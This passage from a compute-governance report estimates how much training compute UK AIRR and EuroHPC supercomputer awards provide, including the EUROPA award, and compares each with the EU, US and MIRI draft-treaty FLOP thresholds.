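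The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* page still lists Dawn as part of AIRR, but on 15 October 2026 UKRI replaced it with Zenith in the two smallest access routes. AMD rates Zenith's MI355X GPUs at about 2,500 TFLOP/s each in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so a GPU-hour on Zenith provides about 2.5 times as many FLOP as one on Isambard-AI. UKRI states every award in GPU-hours rather than node-hours. The conversions below are for Isambard-AI unless otherwise stated.

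### The smaller routes

The Gateway route is for first-time users and people who want to test their code before applying for more compute. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* notice offers researchers at UK universities, companies and other organisations 10,000 GPU-hours, which must be used within three months. This is enough to run four or five GPUs continuously for that period.

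Even this award can exceed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers would need approval under MIRI's draft. On Isambard-AI at 40% utilisation, a project would have to put about 70% of its hours into a single run to reach that level. At 25% utilisation, the whole award would fall just short, at 8.9 × 10^21 FLOP. On Zenith, the same award converts to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP and would pass 10^22 even at 25% utilisation. Few Gateway projects are likely to spend their hours this way, since the route is meant for trials and benchmarks. But a small group could use the award to train about eleven models the size of OpenEuroLLM's 2.15-billion-parameter ones.

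Rapid Access offers twice as much, 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, or 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. It is open to UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized businesses developing an AI product they have not yet launched. In its Rapid Access notice, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises to review applications weekly and give successful applicants access within two weeks of applying.

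Projects on either route can ask for one 50% top-up if they have used more than 90% of their hours and have enough time left to use the rest. This can raise a Gateway award to 15,000 GPU-hours and a Rapid Access award to 30,000, or 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On Zenith, 30,000 GPU-hours is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly above the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. A start-up could in principle reach that threshold through the fastest and least demanding AIRR route.

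The Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, was the next step up. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* notice offered between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months to researchers in universities, industry and other organisations. That is 7.1 × 10^22 to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP on Isambard-AI and about 16% less on Dawn. The call budget was 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 13 projects at the maximum or 40 at the minimum.

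UKRI released a full Innovator award only after the project had shown that its work was feasible and could scale up, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. It expected applicants to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award already, and treated the first month as a trial for those who had not. A team that had never run a large job therefore could not start a six-month training run on the first day.

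### Awards for large scientific projects

The government announced a much larger call in November 2025, in *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025). It covered AI work in materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies, as well as AI systems meant to automate scientific discovery. Universities, public research bodies, charities and UK-registered businesses could apply. Applicants could request any amount between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*.

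The hours had to be used within six months. On Isambard-AI, the awards convert to between 2.8 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The smallest is about half the compute OpenEuroLLM used to train Prelude 9B, and the largest is more than two and a half times that amount. A project with the largest award would have passed 10^24 FLOP if it had put at least 70% of its hours into one run. On Dawn, a million GPU-hours would convert to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the project would have needed about 84% of them to reach 10^24.

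In 2026 UKRI replaced this call and the Innovator route with a single one, the *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July. It kept the same scientific priorities and the same call budget of 8 million GPU-hours, but offered time only on Isambard-AI. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, for use over 6 or 12 months. The calculation for the largest possible award is:

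1,400,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 1.99 × 10^24 FLOP

| | GPU-hours | FLOP | Relative to 10^24 | Relative to 10^25 | Relative to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest award | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10^22 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| A run the size of Prelude 9B | 383,000 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| Award ceiling | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
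| Call budget | 8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The maximum award could supply twice the compute allowed under MIRI's proposed ban, a fifth of the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of the American states' thresholds. The ban would affect more than the few largest projects, because any award above about 700,000 GPU-hours, half the maximum, could supply enough compute for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

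No plausible error in the conversion would bring a single award to 10^25 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate for the largest award rises to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training in 8-bit arithmetic could at most double that to 5 × 10^24. Even if the chips ran at their full dense 8-bit speed throughout the award, the total would be 9.97 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

The call budget exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by only 14%, and at 25% utilisation it falls to 7.1 × 10^24. A single project would need about 7 million GPU-hours, or 88% of the call budget, to train a model at the threshold. UKRI could instead fund five projects at the maximum award, or 160 at the minimum.

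The revoked US executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained on biological sequences. An engineering biology project supported by the call could reach it with about 70,000 GPU-hours, close to the minimum award.

### Start-ups and cloud credits

Start-ups can also get AIRR time from Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists up to 1 million GPU-hours per start-up, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Applicants must carry out substantial AI research and development in the UK, and the fund selects them partly on their strategic importance to the country and how much they need the compute. A small or medium-sized company may be eligible for both this offer and the open access call, but UKRI will consider it through only one.

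Sovereign AI seems the most likely of the AIRR routes to produce a general-purpose model. The open access call is for scientific research, so a team training a chatbot would have to present it as a tool for discovery. Sovereign AI lists next-generation models among its priorities, and *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) describes applicants who are building frontier models. A million GPU-hours is far too little for a model near the current frontier, but enough to reach fourteen times the EU's 10^23 indicator.

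Demand far exceeds capacity. In three months, Sovereign AI received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in total, while Isambard-AI can provide at most 48 million in a year. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Prelude's training compute. Together, the requests come to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much compute as one model at the American threshold. In June 2026 Sovereign AI doubled the total available to start-ups, but its announcement did not raise the limit for each company.

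In July 2026 the government also tried commercial cloud services. Under the *Cloud access call*, small and medium-sized businesses could apply for up to £400,000 of cloud credits each, and the government aimed to choose around 20 projects. The call set no limit in GPU-hours, so the compute each award buys depends on the price. At an illustrative price of £2 per H100-hour, £400,000 would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A company could reach 10^24 FLOP only if it paid less than 57 pence an hour.

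| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Open to | FLOP on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | researchers in UK organisations | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | small and medium businesses | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | researchers in UK organisations | 0.7 to 2.1 × 10^23 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | researchers in UK organisations | 0.28 to 1.4 × 10^24 |
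| Sovereign AI | up to 1 million | not stated | start-ups | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | researchers and developers in UK organisations | 0.07 to 2.0 × 10^24 |

### The size of a typical award

There appears to be no public list of AIRR awards with their sizes, so the typical award has to be inferred. The calls state how much applicants may request, not how much UKRI granted, and a pilot call in June 2025, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), did not state a maximum. Some individual recipients are known. For example, the University of Bristol's *Bristol Centre for Supercomputing receives National Infrastructure Excellence Award* describes a cancer research programme that won GPU-hours on Isambard-AI through UKRI's competitions.

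The number of projects gives a rough upper limit on the average award. A government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). If those projects had shared every GPU on Isambard-AI and Dawn equally for a full year, each would have received about 137,000 GPU-hours, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The true average is probably well below this, because companies and public bodies also used the machines, no supercomputer is busy all the time, and Isambard-AI formally launched only in July 2025.

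Most awards are probably much smaller than the average. Gateway and Rapid Access take applications all year, as Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* explains, while the large calls have fixed deadlines and room for a few dozen projects. The most common award is therefore likely to be 10,000 or 20,000 GPU-hours, which is 1.4 or 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP and less than 0.3% of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The few large projects could still account for most of the hours, because one award at the open access ceiling uses as many hours as 140 Gateway awards.

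### Rules on who gets the hours and when

None of UKRI's published criteria for these routes refers to training FLOP or a model's capabilities. Assessors consider ethics and responsible research, but the ceilings exist mainly to share a scarce resource. The other allocation rules have the same purpose, and they affect both whether a project gets an award and how quickly it can train a model.

Projects in the open access call are subject to usage quotas throughout their lifetime, so that a few large users cannot crowd out the rest. UKRI does not give the size of the quotas in the call. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would keep 160 GPUs running continuously for 12 months, or 320 for six months. A developer would normally prefer to train on more chips for less time, and 1,024 GPUs would use up the award in 57 days. A strict quota would therefore slow a large run, but it would not lower the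 total FLOP, the measure used in the laws and treaty drafts.

Applicants to the open access call judge one another's proposals, a method called distributed peer review. Each receives up to five proposals to score, and UKRI automatically rejects the application of anyone who misses the review deadline. UKRI divides the applicants into pools so that nobody's scores can affect the ranking of their own proposal. For the earlier AI for Science call, two independent experts reviewed each application.

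UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. It funds the top tier first and the middle tier with whatever remains. When good proposals request more hours than are available, it chooses among them partly at random. Gateway applications go through a similar draw every fortnight, and first-time AIRR users get priority within the top tier.

Dividing the call budget into separate pools makes very large awards harder to fit in. UKRI does not state the number of pools. If there were four equal ones, each would have 2 million GPU-hours, and a project at the ceiling would use 70% of its pool. Only four projects could then receive the maximum, compared with five if the budget were undivided.

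Companies face a further limit because free compute counts as a government subsidy. UKRI caps the share of a project's total eligible costs that the compute may cover, and the company must fund the rest. The cap is lower for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, than for feasibility studies and industrial research. The table shows how much a company must spend under each cap for every £1 of compute it receives.

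| Company size | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | £0.43 (70% cap) | £1.22 (45% cap) |
| Medium | £0.67 (60% cap) | £1.86 (35% cap) |
| Large, Gateway only | £1.00 (50% cap) | £3.00 (25% cap) |

For a large award this can be a serious obstacle. If UKRI valued a GPU-hour at £2, again for illustration, the maximum award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would be worth £2.8 million. A small company would have to contribute £1.2 million of its own for industrial research, or £3.4 million for experimental development. Software development and staff training can count towards these sums. Universities do not have to meet the caps, so an academic group could use the maximum award to train a model with far less money than a start-up would need.

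UKRI does not limit how many applications an organisation can submit. On the Gateway route, a researcher can apply more than once, but each application must stand alone. This rule should prevent applicants from openly splitting one training run across several small awards. In the Innovator and AI for Science calls, a researcher could lead only one application.

Finally, in the large calls, UKRI and the department responsible for AIRR reserve the right to pause a project's access when a high-priority project or an urgent national need requires the machine. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. A training run can usually resume from its last saved copy, but a long pause could leave a project with unused hours when its 6 or 12 months run out.

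## EuroHPC AI Factory calls: awards from 5,000 to several million GPU-hours

EuroHPC is the EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments and gives researchers and companies time on them. Its standing calls for AI companies offer from 5,000 to about 4 million GPU-hours per project. On the H100s of MareNostrum 5, the EuroHPC machine in Barcelona, that is 7.1 × 10^21 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest award is more than half of the EU's 10^25 threshold and nearly three times the UK ceiling. EuroHPC also has an older route for exceptionally large projects, through which it awarded about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to one project in 2024.

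### The machines and how EuroHPC shares them

EuroHPC controls only part of the time on its machines, because the host countries pay part of the cost. It manages 35% of the capacity of the smaller machines and up to 50% of the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) limits companies that apply through the AI calls to 30% of EuroHPC's share, and scientific AI projects to 25%.

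The AI calls are part of the "AI Factories" programme. Each factory combines a supercomputer with data, training courses and engineers who help users run their code. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026) counts 19 of them, plus 13 "antennas", national offices that use another country's supercomputer remotely. In January 2026 most of the factories were still waiting for their new machines, and several were offering time on existing ones. The governing board chose a supplier for LUMI-AI, the Finnish factory's new machine, in August 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page. Spain, Portugal and Turkey are sharing the cost of a €129 million AI upgrade to MareNostrum 5 with EuroHPC, according to FCT, Portugal's research funding agency. With newer chips, the same number of GPU-hours could soon support much more training.

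The table covers the four machines that matter most for large AI projects, each with four GPUs per node. The last column shows how much training compute all AI companies together could get from each machine in a year if EuroHPC controlled half the machine, gave companies their full 30% and kept every GPU busy.

| Machine | GPUs | FLOP per node-hour | All AI companies together, FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
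| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 custom A100s | 2.1 × 10^18 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| LUMI (Finland) | about 11,900 MI250Xs | 2.2 × 10^18 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | 4,480 H100s | 5.7 × 10^18 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 GH200s | 5.7 × 10^18 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

On the three older machines, a company could not train a model with 10^25 FLOP within a year even if EuroHPC gave it the whole industrial share. But on JUPITER, such a run would take about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity, so only EuroHPC's rules on award size prevent it.

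### The modes for companies

Three of EuroHPC's application routes, which it calls access modes, are for industrial AI. According to the LUMI centre, they are free for start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies working on AI, while larger companies pay for what they use. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list several eligible countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel and Ukraine. A British start-up can therefore apply to both EuroHPC and AIRR.

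Playground is for newcomers. It awards 5,000 GPU-hours, according to *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, late-2025 slides from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. Applications are checked for eligibility and technical feasibility but do not compete with each other, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). The award would be enough to train two of OpenEuroLLM's 2.15-billion-parameter models on Leonardo, or about five on MareNostrum 5. By the standard conversion, it is below 10^22 FLOP on all four machines, unlike the UK's smallest award.

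Fast Lane offers 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours to companies that already know how to use a supercomputer. According to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, applicants must choose a single machine, so they cannot combine hours from two. Even the largest award provides less than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

A company that wants more than 50,000 GPU-hours has to apply for Large Scale access, which has two deadlines a month. A panel of experts judges proposals on innovation and impact. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, skip this evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

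Researchers have their own mode, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which also admits companies taking part in EU-funded research. It counts node-hours.

| Mode | Award | Time to use it | Decision | FLOP on Leonardo | FLOP on LUMI | FLOP on MareNostrum 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 |
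| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | 0.5 to 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.6 to 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 to 7.1 × 10^22 |
| Large Scale | more than 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days | from 2.6 × 10^22 | from 2.8 × 10^22 | from 7.1 × 10^22 |
| AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month | 0.4 to 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.4 to 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 to 5.1 × 10^23 |

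### The ceiling on Large Scale awards

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* page gives the minimum size of a Large Scale award and the longest duration, one year, but no maximum size. The IT4Innovations slides give 2.4 million GPU-hours, while a copy of the call text on the grants website Granted, *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, gives 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal on MareNostrum 5.

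The second figure is the better guide for MareNostrum 5 because the call text sets a separate maximum for each machine and uses MareNostrum 5 as a worked example, while the slides give one range for the whole mode. The second figure is also exactly 12% of the GPU-hours that 4,480 GPUs provide in twelve 30-day months, so EuroHPC evidently calculated it from the size of the machine.

No project can actually use that many hours, however. The call also limits a project on MareNostrum 5 to 339,000 GPU-hours a month. At that rate 4,644,864 hours would last 13.7 months, although the call text gives the result of the same division as 12, and the longest award is 12 months. The working ceiling is therefore:

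339,000 GPU-hours × 12 months = 4,068,000 GPU-hours

4,068,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The next table converts each figure for three machines. The LUMI and Leonardo columns show only what the same number of hours would amount to there, since those machines have their own limits.

| GPU-hours | Where the figure comes from | MareNostrum 5 | LUMI | Leonardo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
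| 2,400,000 | IT4Innovations slides | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 4,068,000 | monthly limit for 12 months | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 4,644,864 | stated maximum per proposal | 6.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

All nine results lie between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A project could break the training ban in MIRI's draft treaty on any of the three machines. On MareNostrum 5, a project running at the monthly limit could break it in about two months, and in a little over six months it could match the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3.

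The margin below 10^25 FLOP is smaller than in the UK. Using the monthly limit for a full year at 50% utilisation would give 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If training in 8-bit arithmetic also made the run 40% faster, the total would reach 10^25, which is demanding but possible. The same number of hours on LUMI or Leonardo would stay far below the threshold.

The monthly limit keeps one project from crowding out the others. If EuroHPC controls half of MareNostrum 5 and gives companies 30% of that half, companies share about 490,000 GPU-hours a month. A single project at the limit would use 69% of this. Demand has exceeded supply, and according to a notice in the call text, MareNostrum 5 and LUMI are closed to new Large Scale awards. While this lasts, a company that wants the largest possible award has to apply for Leonardo or JUPITER.

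JUPITER is the main uncertainty because the available call text mentions it without giving its limit for Large Scale awards. An award there would need about 7 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. If EuroHPC allowed one project 12% of JUPITER, as it does on MareNostrum 5, the ceiling would be about 25 million GPU-hours, or 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. EuroHPC seems unlikely to allow that much, given how little of the machine it has offered through its other calls.

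### Node-hours in the science mode

IT4Innovations puts awards in the AI for Science mode at 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) confirms the unit, because it also states the resources on each machine in node-hours. If the figures were in GPU-hours, the awards would be a quarter as large, and only the biggest, on MareNostrum 5, would exceed 10^23 FLOP.

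The value of one award also supports reading the figure as node-hours. *EuroHPC Compute Grant*, by team member vantuan5644, describes an award of 60,000 node-hours, worth about $300,000, on the A100s of MeluXina, a smaller EuroHPC machine in Luxembourg. With four GPUs per node, that is $1.25 per GPU-hour, a believable price for an A100. If the award were 60,000 GPU-hours, the price would be $5 per GPU-hour, which is expensive for a chip of that age. Counted in node-hours, the award converts to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

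The largest science award, 90,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5, is 360,000 GPU-hours or 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is slightly less than the training compute of Prelude 9B, and about an eleventh of what a company can get on the same machine through Large Scale access, which is open only to industry. Proposals from EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation, but they are still limited to the machines available. In spring 2026, Leonardo and MeluXina were closed to new projects in the science mode because of high demand, according to Granted's copy of the EuroHPC *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*.

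### Regular and Extreme Scale access

EuroHPC's two older access modes, Regular and Extreme Scale, are open to academia, industry and the public sector for large computing projects of any kind, including AI. Allocations under both last 12 months and are measured in node-hours. Decisions take four months for Regular access and six for Extreme Scale, which would be too slow for a start-up that needs compute quickly.

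Slides from IT4Innovations give a range of 20,000 to 1.8 million node-hours for Regular access. The upper figure cannot apply to GPUs, because the largest supply of GPU time the slides list for any EuroHPC machine was 527,040 node-hours, on JUPITER. One project could have at most 220,000 of these, which is 880,000 GPU-hours or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The maximum on Leonardo was also 220,000 node-hours, but only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP because its chips are slower. The maximum was 150,000 node-hours on LUMI (3.3 × 10^23 FLOP) and 100,000 on MareNostrum 5 (5.7 × 10^23 FLOP).

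Extreme Scale access ranges from 100,000 to 3 million node-hours. On MareNostrum 5 or JUPITER, 3 million node-hours would be 12 million GPU-hours, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. On Leonardo it would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and on LUMI 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The slides do not distinguish GPU nodes from CPU nodes for this range, and the maximum may well have been set with CPU nodes in mind, since MareNostrum 5 offered 3.3 million CPU node-hours in the Regular call.

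EuroHPC has nevertheless granted nearly as much on GPUs. In 2024 it gave the EuroLingua-GPT project, led by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and AI Sweden, 8.8 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5. Fraunhofer IAIS's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) attributes the award to Extreme Scale access, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* page records it as 2.2 million node-hours, which confirms the four GPUs per node. By the standard conversion, the award is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, 25% above the EU's threshold. It is enough to run about 1,000 H100s for a year.

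Even with an award of this size, the partners may not have trained any single model with 10^25 FLOP. Doing so would have taken 80% of their hours. Their planned model of 180 billion parameters would have needed about 9.3 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. They also planned to use the same hours for smaller models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, experiments on data quality and several rounds of fine-tuning. At 25% utilisation, the whole award would come to only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

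Extreme Scale access remains open. The two rounds in 2026 covered LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER (LUMI, *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open*), and EuroHPC announced on 17 November that its board had approved another set of projects. Extreme Scale is therefore the only standing access mode with a proven route past 10^25 FLOP. It is harder to judge whether EuroHPC would repeat an award as large as EuroLingua's. That award of 2.2 million node-hours was about 45% of the time EuroHPC could allocate on MareNostrum 5 in a year, assuming it controls half the machine, and far more projects now compete for that time.

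### Typical and largest awards

By January 2026 EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. Many of these hours were on nodes without GPUs, so the average is a poor guide to the size of AI awards. EuroHPC's pages on individual language-model projects are more useful, although they sometimes give the wrong unit.

EuroHPC JU's pages for two awards on Leonardo, both of which began in June 2025, almost certainly mislabel GPU-hours as node-hours. The *Velvet* page lists 4 million node-hours over three months for the Italian company Almawave, and the *Minerva v. 2* page lists 7 million over a year for a project building an Italian language model. Using 4 million node-hours in three months would take more than half of Leonardo, and EuroHPC controls at most half. Minerva's 7 million would exceed the machine's entire industrial share for a year, which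 is about 4.5 million node-hours. EuroHPC also measures awards under its industrial modes in GPU-hours.

The correction determines which side of the threshold Minerva falls on. Its award is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP when measured in GPU-hours, but would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP if the same figure were in node-hours. The correction also shows that 2.4 million GPU-hours was never a general ceiling on EuroHPC's awards to companies.

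Smaller awards may also have GPU-hours mislabelled as node-hours. *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*, another EuroHPC JU page, lists 129,621 node-hours on MareNostrum 5 for a company owned by the Basque government. That is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if the figure is actually in GPU-hours and 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP if it is in node-hours. The award of 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo for a 27-billion-parameter model is also uncertain. It is well above the Regular maximum for that machine, so it must have come through another route. If awards through that route were measured in GPU-hours, this one would be only a quarter as large.

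Most awards to academic and public bodies are easier to interpret. Two projects on MareNostrum 5 each received 32,000 node-hours, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. EuroHPC JU's *Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models via Continual Pretraining* describes one, which extends the training of existing models to more languages. EuroHPC JU's *Tower-v3* describes the other, which adapts models of 2 to 70 billion parameters to handle longer texts. The Commission's translation service received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo to continue training an existing model on EU documents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*.

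The table adds four more projects, all from EuroHPC JU. *Slovene Sovereign AI* is developing a model for Slovene. *EuroDistil-Compact* trains a model of 3 billion parameters to imitate several larger ones. *Curriculum Learning for large language models in low-resource languages* and *Scaling language models for low-resource languages* deal with languages that have little written text to train on.

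| Project | Machine | Start | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovene Sovereign AI | Leonardo | December 2025 | 160,000 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
| Commission translation service | Leonardo | July 2024 | 200,000 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% |
| Tower-v3 | MareNostrum 5 | May 2025 | 128,000 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2% |
| EuroDistil-Compact | MareNostrum 5 | August 2026 | 320,000 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5% |
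| Curriculum Learning | Leonardo | October 2024 | 980,000 | 5.1 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Scaling language models | Leonardo | May 2024 | 1.7 million | 8.8 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Velvet | Leonardo | June 2025 | 4 million | 2.1 × 10^24 | 21% |
| Minerva 2 | Leonardo | June 2025 | 7 million | 3.6 × 10^24 | 36% |
| EuroLingua-GPT | MareNostrum 5 | May 2024 | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10^25 | 125% |

A typical award for a language-model project is thus one or two times 10^23 FLOP, about 1% or 2% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This estimate is based on a selection of projects and leaves out the many Playground and Fast Lane awards, which are even smaller. Tower-v3 and the translation service use their hours to further train existing models, and typical awards reach the level at which MIRI's draft would prohibit such training.

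### The 2024 Grand Challenge and OpenEuroLLM

Before the AI Factory calls opened in April 2025, EuroHPC gave start-ups computing time through the Large AI Grand Challenge competition. Under the rules in AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, up to four winners would each receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on either LUMI or Leonardo. The four winners, announced in June 2024, included the translation companies Unbabel and Tilde and the Belgian start-up Textgain, which analyses hate speech. All four had 12 months to develop the large models they had proposed, according to LUMI.

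Each prize provided about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP on Leonardo, or 1.1 × 10^24 on LUMI if LUMI's hours referred to whole MI250X packages. A fifth start-up, Spain's Multiverse Computing, narrowly missed a prize but received 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5, which is why TNW (2024) put the total at 8.8 million hours instead of 8 million. Because MareNostrum 5's H100s are much faster than the GPUs in the other two machines, those hours come to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at least as much as any winner got. EuroHPC has since awarded a far larger grant by competition, the EUROPA award, which reserves 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one model.

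In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM became the first AI project with "strategic access" to several EuroHPC centres, a route separate from the competitions and standing calls. The consortium holds over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Ten million hours would provide 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP if all were on Leonardo, or 1.4 × 10^25 if all were on the two machines with H100-class chips. An equal split among the four machines would give 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

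A single model is unlikely to use anything like that much, because developers normally keep a training run on one machine and the consortium also needs some of the same hours for experiments. A dense model with 32 billion parameters, three and a half times the size of Prelude 9B, would need 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 10 trillion tokens. That is about 1.3 million GPU-hours on JUPITER (13% of the allocation) or 3.7 million on Leonardo (37%). To reach 10^25 FLOP with such a model, OpenEuroLLM would have to train it on 52 trillion tokens, well beyond the 36 trillion used for the longest-trained language model among the Commission's examples.

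## The EUROPA award: 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for one model

In June 2026 the European Commission awarded a consortium, EUROPA, up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year to train an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. By the standard conversion, 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC's four main GPU machines over a year comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the percentage applies only to the machine time that EuroHPC controls, the award is about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The model may need less than either amount, depending on its design.

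### The competition and the winner

The European Commission and EuroHPC opened the competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, on 13 February 2026 and closed it two months later. They wanted one project to train a general-purpose model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. In the call, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the Commission asked for a "computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" and suggested a mixture-of-experts design.

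Cineca, the centre that runs Leonardo, lists the main conditions in its announcement *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A private company had to lead the project, and the industrial partners had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join them. Applicants had to show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and that they could work in all the official EU languages. The winner must publish the model's weights and architecture and comply fully with the AI Act.

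None of these conditions limits training FLOP. If the finished model passes 10^25, the systemic-risk duties apply despite its open licence.

On 19 June the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a Milan company founded in 2016 as iGenius, leads the consortium and sells AI systems to banks, governments and heavy industry. Two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer are partners, including Fraunhofer IAIS, which also led EuroLingua-GPT.

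Domyn easily meets the rule on experience. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier Domyn models, with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. The rule on EU control is harder for outsiders to check. Marchandon's Reuters report, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, names G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, among Domyn's backers. Domyn would not give Reuters details of its funding. Foreign investment does not amount to foreign control, and the Commission was evidently satisfied that Domyn met the rule.

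### How much compute 2.5% is

The Commission, EuroHPC and Domyn all announced the award as a percentage, without a figure in GPU-hours. Cineca refers applicants to a separate guide for the detailed terms. We therefore have to estimate the size of the award from the machines. The GPU counts below come from the Wikipedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, and the speeds are the dense 16-bit figures used throughout this report.

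| Machine | GPUs | Peak per GPU, TFLOP/s | Whole machine, exaFLOP/s | 2.5% for a year at 40% utilisation, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 989 | 23.3 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| Leonardo | 13,824 | 358 | 4.9 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| LUMI | 11,912 | 383 | 4.6 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 989 | 4.4 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Together | 53,752 | | 37.2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The calculation for the last row is:

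37.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds × 0.40 × 0.025 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

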